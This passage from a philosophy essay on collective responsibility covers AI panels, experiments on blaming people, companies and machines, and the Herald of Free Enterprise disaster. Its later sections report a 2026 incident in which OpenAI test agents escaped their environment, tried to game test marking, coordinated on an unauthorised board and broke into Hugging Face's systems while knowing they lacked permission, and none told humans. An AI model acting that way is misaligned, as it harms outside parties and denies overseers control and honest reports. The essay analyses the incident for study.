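- If the members divide between two sets of answers, the rule favours neither set as such.
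- It settles each question only from the members' answers to that question.
- Its result stays the same if another member adopts that result.

No rule can do all of this. The theorem does not rule out the premise-based panel, because the panel does not use the models' own figures for the expected number of days.

A panel of models, like a committee, can reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies List and Pettit's theory of group agency to groups of AI agents, such as a fully automated company, and suggests that these groups may have beliefs and goals distinct from those of their members.

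The theorems don't apply to every panel. They assume that each member gives a consistent answer to every question, but each model on the restraint panel answers only one. Dividing the questions this way is enough to explain why that panel's verdict is even further from any of its members' answers. Where the theorems do apply, they show only that a panel's verdicts are not simply its models' verdicts. They don't settle whether the panel is an agent, or whether the engineers who chose its questions are to blame for its mistakes.

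### When several agents count as one

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a formal test of whether a group is an agent. Roughly, a group is an agent if people can predict what it does by treating it as a single agent that rationally pursues a goal. The prediction must also hold if somebody changes the group's members or their circumstances.

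The test compares two causal models. A detailed model describes each member, including how its way of deciding responds to everything else. A simpler model replaces the members with a single decision-maker. One translation, τ, turns outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one, and another, ω, does the same for changes that somebody might make. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every change *y* that ω can translate,

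τ(outcomes of the detailed model after *y*) = outcomes of the simple model after ω(*y*),

where the two sides must match in their probabilities. The decision-maker in the simple model must also be rational, which usually means that it chooses whatever gives it the highest expected utility, however the rest of the model works. Anything at all would count as an agent if its goal could be one on which every outcome scores the same. So Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if it would behave differently under at least some changes to the rest of the model.

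One of their examples is actor-critic, a common design for learning systems. The actor chooses actions that the critic scores highly, and the critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring. Neither tries to maximise the reward. But a simple model with one agent that does try to maximise it passes the test, so the system as a whole has a goal that neither part has.

They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Each citizen benefits from pollution in her own country but suffers from the total across all five. The citizens vote on how much their country will pollute, and the researchers then change how much individual citizens want pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. If each country is an agent, a single set of preferences for each country should be enough to predict the new pollution levels.

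Treating each country as one agent worked well when the country took the median of its citizens' votes. The prediction error was 89 per cent smaller than when assuming that pollution would stay the same, and 95 per cent smaller under a more elaborate voting rule, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. When each country let a randomly chosen citizen decide, the predictions were 9 per cent worse than assuming no change. So whether it helps to treat a population as one agent can depend on its voting rule, which supports the earlier suggestion that only some committees have attitudes of their own.

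Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that no non-trivial agent emerges under certain conditions. The main one is that each part's way of deciding stays the same whatever happens to the rest of the system and its surroundings. The simple model must also preserve every difference in the information the supposed agent uses to decide. The restraint panel seems to meet these conditions if its models never learn from the results. If the manufacturer switched to a belt that often injured people and nobody updated the statistics, the panel would go on approving belts as before. On this test, it follows a fixed policy and does not pursue the patients' safety. A larger system that included the hospital's engineers, who would notice the injuries and retrain the harm model, might pass.

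Passing the test would not make a system a moral agent, since an actor-critic system can pass without representing anyone's interests. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, lists moral agency in non-human collectives as contested. He calls moral agency in individual non-humans controversial, and thinks it unlikely that any AI technology has it. A panel might belong in either category, depending on whether we count it as a group of models or as one machine.

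### Members with no guilt to lend

When the chemical company Acme polluted a river, its environmental officer could at least feel remorse on its behalf, and Collins thinks such remorse could belong to the company. A panel of language models has no such officer, and unless the models themselves can feel guilt, which nobody has shown, the panel can't get guilt from its members in this way.

De Haan requires only that a group's members be able to recognise moral reasons and bring them into its decisions. Language models are more likely to meet this condition than the hospital's original discharge system, because they might change their verdict if told that the woman was afraid to be alone. But GPT-4.1 tends to agree with whichever model answered first, so a changed verdict may not always reflect a recognised reason. Hormio would also require some of the members to be moral agents, which raises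 the question of guilt again for each model.

Unlike the members of a human committee, several members of a panel may also be copies of the same model, as they were in Keshmirian and colleagues' experiment. If three models are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 80 per cent of the time, no more often than one model alone. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) warns that shared training can make models converge on the same wrong answer and outvote a minority that has the right one.

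*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) describes a way to test whether a panel's moral verdicts differ from those of its underlying model. It takes 100 everyday cases on which human judges agreed and measures how often the panel's majority gives the same answer as the model gives alone. If the two always matched, the panel's verdict would just be the model's own. Copies of the model that always agreed would also never produce the discursive dilemma, which requires members to disagree, so the main formal argument that the panel has a view of its own would not apply.

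Copies of a model can still give different answers if engineers ask them different questions. The hospital could fill all three places on the restraint panel with copies of one model, and separately ask that model whether it is permissible to strap Mr Ellis to his bed. If the panel approved the restraint but the model answered no, the most likely explanation would be the way the engineers had divided the question.

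## How people blame a person, a company and a machine for the same act

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) compares how people judge the same act by a person, a company and a machine. In its stories, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is an employee in one version, a subcontractor called Jarvis Ltd. in another, and a robot that can make its own decisions in the third.

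Such comparisons matter most to philosophers who accept response-dependence, the view that people's fitting reactions determine who is responsible. If people readily blame agents they believe cannot feel, that is some evidence against the claim that only an agent capable of guilt can be responsible.

### The fertiliser experiment

Stuart and Kneer also varied whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether the season was dry, so that many people fell ill, or so wet that nobody did. This made twelve stories. Each of 513 people in the United States read one and rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong Jarvis's action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved. They also rated how far they agreed that Jarvis knew he would pollute the water, and that he wanted to.

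Whether Jarvis knew affected participants' judgments far more than whether he was a man, a company or a robot. On average, they judged the act wrong if he knew and not wrong if he didn't, for all three types of agent. Knowledge explained about 22 per cent of the variation in blame not explained by the other factors, while the type of agent explained about 4 per cent. Participants blamed the company almost exactly as much as they blamed the man. They blamed the robot somewhat less than the man, except when it didn't know and nobody fell ill, where the difference was not significant.

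Participants ascribed much the same knowledge to all three agents, although Stuart and Kneer had expected them to hesitate about the robot's mind. They also ascribed similar desires to all three, and on average did not think any of them wanted to pollute the water. To check whether participants meant only figuratively that the robot "knew", Stuart and Kneer offered four wordings on one screen: Jarvis knew, Jarvis "knew" (in inverted commas), Jarvis had information, and Jarvis was aware. Participants did not favour the more cautious wordings for the robot.

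However, the participants read in half the stories that Jarvis knew. The experiment therefore shows how people blame a robot they believe knows what it is doing, not whether any real machine does. The daughter of the woman who fell has no such assurance that the discharge system understood its own estimate.

Strangely, when the robot knew about the pollution, participants blamed it less if people fell ill than if nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect, because people usually blame humans more when the outcome is worse. They suggest that when somebody gets hurt, people look for a human who is really responsible, and so blame the robot less. The effect only just reached statistical significance, with roughly 43 people reading each story, so it may be a fluke.

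### Blaming companies that cannot feel

Stuart and Kneer did not ask whether Jarvis Ltd. could feel anything, but other experiments suggest that most participants would have said no. According to *Intuitions about consciousness* (Knobe and Prinz, 2008), an entity's physical makeup has a special influence on whether people ascribe conscious states to it. The study's participants were willing to say that a company had an emotion, but less willing when the sentence included the word "feels". Knobe reports in *Scientific American* that people gave exactly the same pattern of answers about Google and God, ascribing many mental states to each but no real feeling.

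Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, object to comparing groups with individuals in this way. A company differs from a person in many ways besides lacking a body, so it is hard to tell which difference people are responding to. They also found that people judged "Microsoft is feeling depressed" about as acceptable as "Microsoft is depressed". The effect of the word "feels" is therefore doubtful, though people may still think that companies feel much less than humans do.

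In four experiments reported in *Corporations are Cyborgs* (Rai and Diermeier, 2015), participants thought that companies could have intentions but could not feel pain. They got angry at companies that did wrong, but had little sympathy for companies that had been wronged. The belief that companies cannot feel helped to explain the lack of sympathy, but it did not prevent the anger. Some of that anger may have been mere frustration, but since participants thought the companies had intentions, some of it was probably closer to resentment.

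Senior executives ascribed more feeling to companies than other participants did. The executives may understand companies better than most people do, or they may just be fond of them. A Strawsonian who wants to consult only well-informed people would have to decide which explanation is right.

Whether a wrongdoer can feel seems to matter more when people consider punishment. In *CEOs imbue organizations with feelings*, Tang and Gray (2018) told 200 people about Wired Up, a ten-person technology firm that had used child labour. Angry members of the public had sent the firm threats with a crossed-out picture of either its headquarters or its chief executive. Participants who saw the chief executive's picture thought the firm more capable of feeling than those who saw the headquarters (4.83 against 4.25 on a scale from 1 to 7) and the threats more painful (4.85 against 3.84). They were also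 slightly more satisfied with the punishment (3.27 against 2.79). The pattern was the same when the study was repeated with 668 people.

Tang and Gray did not specify whose pain they were asking about, so some participants may have been thinking of the chief executive's. They also asked whether the punishment was satisfying, not whether Wired Up deserved blame. People who doubt that a company can suffer may readily blame it and then find it hard to stop, which fits Piovarchy's view.

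Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, doubts that anger can stay directed at a company. He lived in New Orleans in 2010, when an explosion on BP's Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers and started an enormous oil spill. Everyone was angry, he writes, but nobody could work out where to direct it. Some people boycotted BP petrol stations, but BP had sold them years earlier, so the boycott hurt the small businesses that now owned them. The anger soon faded. People could still be angry at BP's executives, but then they were blaming human beings and not the company.

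An experiment in which people choose a number between 1 and 7 would miss all this. But people's anger at a murderer who has fled abroad may fade for much the same reason, since they can do nothing to him, and that wouldn't show he was never a fit target for it.

### Blaming the software and its makers

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, gave 1,153 people stories about AI systems that harm someone. One story is much like the discharge system case. A woman named Taylor goes to a hospital with nausea and discomfort in her left arm. An AI system classifies her as non-critical, and she waits eight hours. In some versions she then sees a doctor, who prescribes medication, and in others she dies of a heart attack. Depending on the version, the system gives no reason for its decision, cites her lack of earlier illnesses, or cites the fact that she is a woman. Participants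 rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and the hospital each deserved.

Participants blamed the hospital a good deal more if Taylor died, and the developer more if the system cited her sex. Each of these changed how much they blamed the system at most slightly. Most people would surely blame a triage nurse more for turning a patient away because she was a woman, so participants do not seem to have judged the system as they would judge a nurse.

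How participants explained their ratings best predicted how much they blamed the system. Across three studies, Lima and colleagues sorted the explanations into four overlapping categories. In 417 explanations, participants stressed the machine's own role or said outright that it was to blame, while in 174 they rejected the idea of blaming a machine. They mentioned its programming in 443 and how people used it in 194. Other things being equal, participants in the first category blamed the system 1.8 points more, and those who rejected the idea blamed it 1.4 points less. The statistical model accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in blame for the system with these categories, compared with 3 per cent without them.

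Lima and colleagues conclude that people blame an AI system if they think blaming it is suitable. This is somewhat circular, because a participant who gives the system 5 out of 6 for blame and then writes "the system is to blame" has repeated the rating without explaining it. The figures also cannot show whether participants already held a general view about machines or made one up to justify their rating.

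People who blamed the system still blamed its developers. Participants who stressed the machine's role blamed the developer slightly more than others did, by 0.3 points. This should somewhat reassure anyone who worries that companies will use their software as a scapegoat, at least when people can blame as many parties as they like.

Jurors often have to divide a fixed amount of fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI. Each judged two cases, such as one in which a system deleted important business files. For each case, they split 100 per cent of the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. Of the 190 participants whose answers in both cases passed an attention check, 69 gave the AI some fault at least once. One assigned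 it 65 per cent because it deleted the files without checking with anyone.

These participants do not seem to have blamed the AI because they thought it could feel. When asked about the AI systems they use every day, two-thirds of all participants gave the lowest possible rating for both pain and pleasure. The fault they assigned was almost unrelated to how much feeling they thought those systems had (the correlation was 0.11, and the true value may be zero). This evidence is weaker than it looks because so many people gave the same lowest rating and the questions were not about the systems in the cases.

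Nguyen and colleagues then told participants that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again, leaving the AI out. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, the victim's or the user's share went up by more than a trivial amount. Often the participant had scaled up everyone's share in proportion, but in 26 verdicts the victim's or the user's share rose by more than that. So telling people that a machine cannot be at fault may lead some of them to blame the person it hurt. In the hospital's case, they might put more weight on the old woman's signature on the consent form.

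### Language models that act

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, compared people and AI systems in stories about hacking bank accounts. In some, one party ordered the other to hack the accounts. In others, one party asked only for money, and the other decided to get it by hacking. The researchers then swapped the roles. Participants rated the blame for each party separately, from 0 to 100:

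| What happens | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| Human orders AI to hack | 87 | 47 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |
| AI orders human to hack | 87 | 57 |

In the first story, people blamed the AI more because it chose the crime. But in every role, a human got 20 to 40 points more blame than an AI that did the same thing. For example, a human who decided to hack the accounts got 94 points, and an AI that made the same decision got 74. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous than a human, even when the story describes it as making its own choice.

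They also split the AI into two parts, which brings the story closer to a multi-component system. A language model interpreted the user's request and planned the theft, and an agentic tool carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the language model scored 70 for blame, the tool 79 and the user 28. In the same situation, the undivided AI had scored 74 and its user 50. So each part got about as much blame as the whole AI had, and the user got much less for the same request.

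Carro and Lagnado conclude that dividing the system also made people see the AI as less of a cause. But they compare the undivided AI's score of 80 with the language model's 69. The tool scored 78, so people may just have seen the part that planned and did not act as a little less of a cause. Participants did not rate the divided system as a whole, so the experiment cannot show whether they would blame the system as well as its parts. In the story, both parts also joined in the theft knowingly, unlike the three models on the restraint panel.

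The newer experiments broadly agree with the fertiliser study. Many people blame machines to some extent, though usually less than they blame a person who does the same thing. How much they blame each depends a lot on the setting. Carro and Lagnado cite studies of driverless cars in which people blamed the system more than the human, and one in healthcare in which they blamed both about equally.

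### Whether common practice is evidence

Stuart and Kneer argue that blame is a social phenomenon, and that public opinion often decides who is blameworthy. Public opinion certainly decides who gets blamed, but a town that blames an innocent stranger for a fire does not make him blameworthy. Even on a response-dependent account, people's attitudes make someone blameworthy only if those attitudes are informed and fitting. For philosophers who think that ill will exists before anyone resents it, these experiments show only what people believe about blame.

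A defender of common practice can reply that the participants' responses look fairly fitting. They blamed Jarvis when he knew about the pollution and largely excused him when he did not. They blamed whoever chose the crime more than someone who had only asked for money. Strawson draws the same distinctions in his account of excuses. Participants also distinguished blame from causation. When a human ordered the AI to hack the accounts, they gave the AI 62 out of 100 as a cause but only 47 for blame.

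Rai and Diermeier's participants got angry at companies even though they believed that companies could not feel. So a Strawsonian who thinks this anger is a mistake cannot explain it by saying that people imagine companies have feelings.

One answer is that people know the fact but have not thought through what follows from it. A gambler may know that past rolls of a die do not affect the next one and still expect a six after a long run without one. Michael McKenna, whose view Shoemaker sets out, holds that only someone who can feel resentment can fully understand the demand it expresses, and he is extremely sceptical that companies can. On this view, people who resent BP have started a conversation with something that cannot take part, and would stop if they thought about it.

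We have independent reason to distrust some of these reactions. Stedtler and Leventi describe research in which men liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands, but not female robots that did the same. A robot's apparent sex has nothing to do with whether it was right to refuse. If the inverse outcome effect is real, it is another example, since making people ill does not excuse polluting their water. But people are also blamed unfairly because of their sex or race, and we do not conclude that blaming people is always a mistake.

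The evidence is mixed on whether closer attention would make people stop blaming machines. In all three of Lima and colleagues' studies, participants who mentioned the developer or the user when explaining their rating blamed the system less. People may lose interest in blaming a machine once they think about who made it. Carro and Lagnado tested this more directly by adding a developer who had skipped the safety checks or ignored their results. Participants blamed the AI about as much as before and the user less. So reminding people of a machine's makers does not seem to be enough to stop them from blaming it.

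Neither study drew attention to the machine's inability to feel guilt. The word "blame" is also ambiguous. Lima and colleagues deliberately left it undefined to capture ordinary intuitions, but people can blame an icy road for a car crash without resenting the road. It would help to ask participants whether they resent the agent, whether it owes anyone an apology, and whether they could forgive it.

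A better test would tell people that the company or the machine cannot feel guilt, give them the best arguments on both sides about why this might matter, and ask again a week later. If most of them still resented the company, it would be hard to keep arguing that they had overlooked something. If their resentment of the company faded but they still resented human wrongdoers, Piovarchy's appeal to the way people blame companies would be weaker.

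## The Herald of Free Enterprise and the Hugging Face attack: who answers for harm done by many parts

The people in these experiments read about one act by one or two agents, but many serious harms have far more contributors, most of whom did only a little wrong. On 6 March 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British car ferry, left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, the ship capsized within minutes, and 193 people died.

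The assistant bosun, who should have closed the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer, who should have made sure they were closed, had gone to the bridge. The captain could not see the doors from there and assumed they were closed because nobody had told him otherwise. Captains in the fleet had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, but managers ashore had refused. Mr Justice Sheen, who led the official inquiry, concluded that a "disease of sloppiness" infected the company from top to bottom.

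Prosecutors charged the company, by then called P&O European Ferries, and seven individuals with manslaughter, but the trial collapsed in 1990. Under English law at the time, a company could be guilty only if someone senior enough to count as its controlling mind was personally guilty. The court would not combine several people's smaller faults to make the company guilty. Parliament changed this with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. An organisation now commits the offence if the way it runs its activities causes a death and falls far below what could reasonably be expected, provided senior management played a substantial part in the failure.

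### Pettit's argument from the ferry

In his 2007 paper *Responsibility Incorporated*, Pettit uses the disaster to argue for holding companies responsible as well as their members. He thinks that if we blame only individuals, the total blame will often be less than the wrong deserves. The assistant bosun was careless, but he did not design a system in which one sleeping man could sink a ship. People who work for a company may also be blameless because they cannot tell how their small contributions will affect what it does. Pettit adds that if companies escaped responsibility, people could set one up to do harm and arrange for each of them to have an excuse.

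Pettit also argues that holding a group responsible can help make it fit to be held responsible. Parents do something similar when they make a teenager answerable for the house before he has quite earned their trust. If shareholders know that others will blame the whole company, they have a reason to put checks on its board and managers, and shareholders in other companies may do the same. Pettit extends the argument to looser groups that are not yet organised enough to answer for themselves.

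This second argument gives a good reason to blame companies but, as Strawson's pessimists would object, it doesn't obviously show that they deserve blame. A teenager who doesn't yet understand what he owes the neighbours isn't blameworthy just because a scolding would teach him.

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap roughly as a case where an agent too simple to be responsible does something, nobody else is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A ferry sunk by a freak wave leaves no gap on this definition, because no agent sank it.

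In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) say Pettit's talk of a shortfall in responsibility is confused. They argue that a bad event does not create a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody must bear. They also deny that people could escape blame by hiding behind a company, since anyone who creates a company to do harm is responsible for creating it.

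Himmelreich's definition partly avoids the first objection because it compares the case with what a person would have been responsible for, rather than starting from the size of the harm. But a gap in his sense need not be a mistake that needs correcting. A toddler who pushes a vase off a table is not to blame, though an adult who did the same would be, and there is nothing wrong with that difference.

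Bhargava and Velasquez also object to using companies as a model for AI. A company consists of agents and acts through them, but in their view an AI system does not. It may therefore be easier to argue directly that a machine is responsible than to argue first that companies are. Their objection is fair for the hospital's discharge system, whose three models only answer questions. It does not fit a system of many AI agents, each of which takes in information and decides for itself what to do.

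### What OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026, AI agents escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

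OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately on test tasks, many of which were impossible. The agents tried to find out how OpenAI would mark the tests so that they could pass without solving the tasks. They were wrong about the marking, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), their efforts did not improve their scores.

The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One of them sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received work traceable to it. Agents whose time was running out passed their notes to successors. Agents could also claim a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. One agent that wanted to take over a missing teammate's job looked for a precedent, announced a countdown and waited for objections before going ahead, and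 the teammate later thanked it.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could help only the others. One agent with a lot of working time left worried about wasting it, but the others persuaded it to go ahead.

### One agent or seven hundred

None of this is enough to make the 700 a single agent. List points out that striking workers may share intentions and coordinate well while each still acts for himself. He thinks we should treat a collective as an agent only if we need to do so to explain what it does. Strikers also make sacrifices for each other, so the agents' sacrifices do not settle the question either.

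The agents' quarrels don't rule out that they formed a group agent. List allows that the members of a real group agent can disagree and struggle for power, as the members of most governments do. One agent gave its peers about forty seconds to veto a risky plan, and another found that somebody had changed its work after it had told everyone to hold off. OpenAI describes the agents as a "complex and amorphous collective" and says it was not perfectly coherent.

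A better reason for doubt is that the agents were so alike. About 95 per cent were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar tasks and the same reason to cheat. If it starts to rain in a park and 700 people run for the bandstand, we can explain this without supposing that the crowd decided anything. Wijk and colleagues used software to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classed 97 as interested in how the tests were marked, and only 21 as wanting to help the others.

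Individual motives explain the agents' decision to join better than they explain how the agents then divided the work. But the board had no procedure for deciding whether to attack Hugging Face, whereas the safety committee had a way to reach a position and then had to abide by it. Hundreds of agents switched to the attack within hours once it looked promising, and over 90 per cent of the 533 on the board in that period soon took part.

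Small teams came closer. One agent asked for consent before emailing a stranger to request access to some data. Another vetoed this as manipulation, and the first accepted the veto and did not send the email. A team that settles a question this way and keeps to the answer has something like a view of its own. Under the causal test of collective agency, whether the 700 had such a view depends partly on how they would have acted in different circumstances, and nobody has tested this.

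### How the agents treated the harm

If the 700 were not one agent, each might still be to blame for its part. Many understood they had no permission to enter Hugging Face's systems. One noted that the attack was out of bounds but reasoned that it should carry on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it, which is a bad excuse that people also make.

A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it thought the activity was malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because it thought doing so would pose a huge ethical risk, but it kept using access it knew was illegitimate. None of the agents told a human what was happening. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six examples of agents considering it, and one of those agents decided that reporting the problem was not its task.

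The discharge system never used the nurse's note, whereas these agents had the relevant consideration available to them, often in their own words, and some of them acted on it. This makes it harder to exempt them by arguing that they cannot recognise moral reasons. An attributionist might say that an agent that saw the objection and continued anyway is comparable to ACME, which knew what its poison would do.

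A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's account of the attack took a milder view. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious. That may be true, but an attributionist can blame someone who doesn't intend harm. For example, if a man speeds through a village to catch a train, an attributionist can blame him for caring so little about the villagers' safety, even though he isn't trying to hit anyone.

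The agents seem to have been more considerate towards each other. When one agent's test set off a false alarm, the agent hurried to clear up the confusion, and others apologised to the board for similar mistakes. An agent whose work had been changed suspected somebody "reckless or malign". These reactions at least look like guilt and resentment, so they bear on the third step of the argument against blaming such systems, which is that the parts have no reactive attitudes.

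The agents corrected some of these mistakes unprompted, which counts in favour of a functional equivalent of guilt, but training on human apologies may also explain it. If the agents did have some equivalent of guilt, a false alarm triggered it but breaking into a company apparently did not.

This evidence has serious weaknesses. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that these copies made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The check on whether agents knew they were doing something unintended covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, although Wijk and colleagues say they note any removal important to their conclusions. And an agent's written reasoning may not be what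 led it to act.

### Who dealt with the consequences

The agents did nothing to make up for the attack. Many stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI then deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. If anyone at Hugging Face wanted an answer, it would have to come from OpenAI.

OpenAI investigated with outside advisers, let METR and Redwood examine over a thousand transcripts, helped Hugging Face with its inquiry, delayed some training runs and tightened its safeguards. In its first statement about its part in the attack, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) thanked Hugging Face for its close collaboration, and Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI in return. OpenAI's statement contained no apology or offer of compensation.

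OpenAI also said that its own customers' data had not been affected. But Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five datasets belonging to Hugging Face customers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

As with the ferry, there had been warnings. The ferry captains' request for a warning light reached people who could have installed one. At OpenAI, a team noticed some of the agents' unauthorised messages and internet use in late May, but the company says that the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

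Hugging Face had not sued OpenAI by about the start of October, according to Punto Informatico's *Attacco contro Hugging Face*. A campaigning legal group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI instead. It asked for a court order to stop such intrusions, but not for damages. Its central claim, quoted in Lotz's (2026) *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." The group also argued that AI companies can't escape the consequences by saying an AI did it, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. OpenAI called the suit baseless.

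On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued, seeking changes to OpenAI's practices, civil penalties and the surrender of any profits from those practices. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as blaming the attack on an "internal culture" that put growth and speed ahead of safety, rather than on rogue machines. Sheen made much the same charge against the ferry company, but a prosecutor in 1990 could do little with it because the law required a guilty individual at the top. Bonta's suit names two OpenAI organisations and allows other defendants to be added later.

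OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It would be a poor excuse for a ferry company to say that its rivals also sailed with their doors open. But the suit's claims are still allegations, and no court had ruled on them when it was filed, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The figure of more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents comes from the company's own reports, and does not mean that there were 80 separate cyberattacks.

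Björnsson and Hess would ask whether OpenAI changed course because it had wronged someone or because it was in trouble. It restricted the model and delayed training before anyone sued, which is slight evidence for the first motive. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI also had its reputation to protect. Its motive will be clearer if the safeguards start to slow the company down after the lawsuits are over.

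### Answering without being at fault

Suppose OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution and the agents had broken out anyway. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that a developer could still be answerable, meaning that others could reasonably ask it to explain and justify what it did. He holds that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she was not careless and showed no ill will.

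Kiener's main example is Williams's blameless driver who kills a child. Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect his judgement. Kiener disagrees, arguing that if the driver shrugged and told the parents it was just bad luck, he would wrong them a second time. On Kiener's view, they are entitled to hear from the driver what happened, what care he took and that he takes their loss seriously.

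He supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner: when someone fails to act on a reason, it becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A father who should have taken his children to the beach today but can't ought to take them tomorrow, or at least say sorry. In the same way, a driver who tried to avoid hitting anyone and failed ought to answer to the victim's family.

OpenAI fits these conditions well. It set up the tests and ran the agents, and anyone who tests hacking skills has an obligation to protect outsiders. Kiener does not require the company to be the only cause of the harm, so it would hardly help OpenAI to object that the agents caused it by their own choices.

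He concludes that harm by AI usually leaves too many people responsible, rather than too few. For an accident involving a self-driving vehicle, he lists the engineers, testers, compliance officers, designers and users who all played a part. The practical problem is then how to deal with so many people. If a child dies, hearing fifty people each explain a fiftieth of the accident may help the family little more than hearing from nobody. A company has the advantage that it can gather the explanations and give one answer.

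Kiener distinguishes answerability from blame, though. A careful developer could give Hugging Face a full and honest answer showing that the developer was not at fault. So his view fills a gap in who must explain the harm, but leaves open whether anyone is to blame for it. In the hospital's case, the woman's daughter would be entitled to an explanation from the people who built and ran the discharge system even if its threshold was reasonable, and after hearing it she might have nobody to resent.

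### Groups of people and machines

We could treat people and machines as members of one group instead of dividing the blame between them. Storrs-Fox's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* starts from a scandal in which Britain's National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk of infection. Many individuals were at fault, but some only slightly, and Storrs-Fox thinks the state as a whole may be the only agent fully to blame. He expects companies and states to include more and more AI agents.

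Storrs-Fox thinks a group with both human and AI members can understand moral matters through the humans, even if the AIs cannot. But he thinks the group is to blame for a particular act only if it could apply that understanding to the act, which requires humans to have played the right sort of role in bringing the act about. He leaves the details of that role for later work.

By this standard, OpenAI and its agents were probably not jointly to blame for the break-in itself. No human directed it, and OpenAI connected the agents' activity with Hugging Face only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. The company's staff did decide to run the tests and chose how closely to watch them, so the group could be to blame for those decisions. It is also doubtful that the agents counted as members of OpenAI, because they were there for testing, and a car on a test track isn't a member of the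 firm that built it.

The hospital case shows why the position of the human members matters. The nurse who noted the old woman's fear had moral understanding and knew the relevant fact, but the hospital had left her out of the decision.

Storrs-Fox argues that we may need to blame the mixed group of people and machines because its human members may not form an agent we could blame instead. The left-handed employees of a company don't form an agent with its own goals, and they wouldn't become one if machines replaced all the right-handed employees. This argument is convincing for a future company in which people and machines are thoroughly mixed. It matters less for OpenAI in July 2026, which had managers, a board and procedures that did not depend on the agents under test.

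### Whether a gap remains

If the agents are not blameworthy, blaming OpenAI for carelessness may still leave part of the wrong unaccounted for. A human hacker who did the same thing would be guilty of deliberately breaking into a company's systems. OpenAI seems at worst to have run a dangerous test without enough supervision, which is a different wrong, however much blame it deserves.

Nobody meant to sail the Herald of Free Enterprise with its doors open. The assistant bosun, the officers and the managers were all careless in different ways, so when we blame the company for its sloppiness, we are adding up faults of the same kind. Pettit's argument therefore works better for the ferry than for the Hugging Face attack, because adding up many people's carelessness does not produce a deliberate break-in.

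The difference would shrink if California proved its claim that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. Even then, the company would resemble someone who knowingly keeps a tiger behind a weak fence. If the tiger mauls a neighbour, the owner is badly at fault, but nobody thinks the law must also find someone who intended the mauling. Bhargava and Velasquez are right that we needn't invent a culprit to account for all the blame. But the agents, unlike a tiger, wrote that they lacked permission and then carried on. Anyone who thinks they understood what they wrote will find the comparison too lenient.

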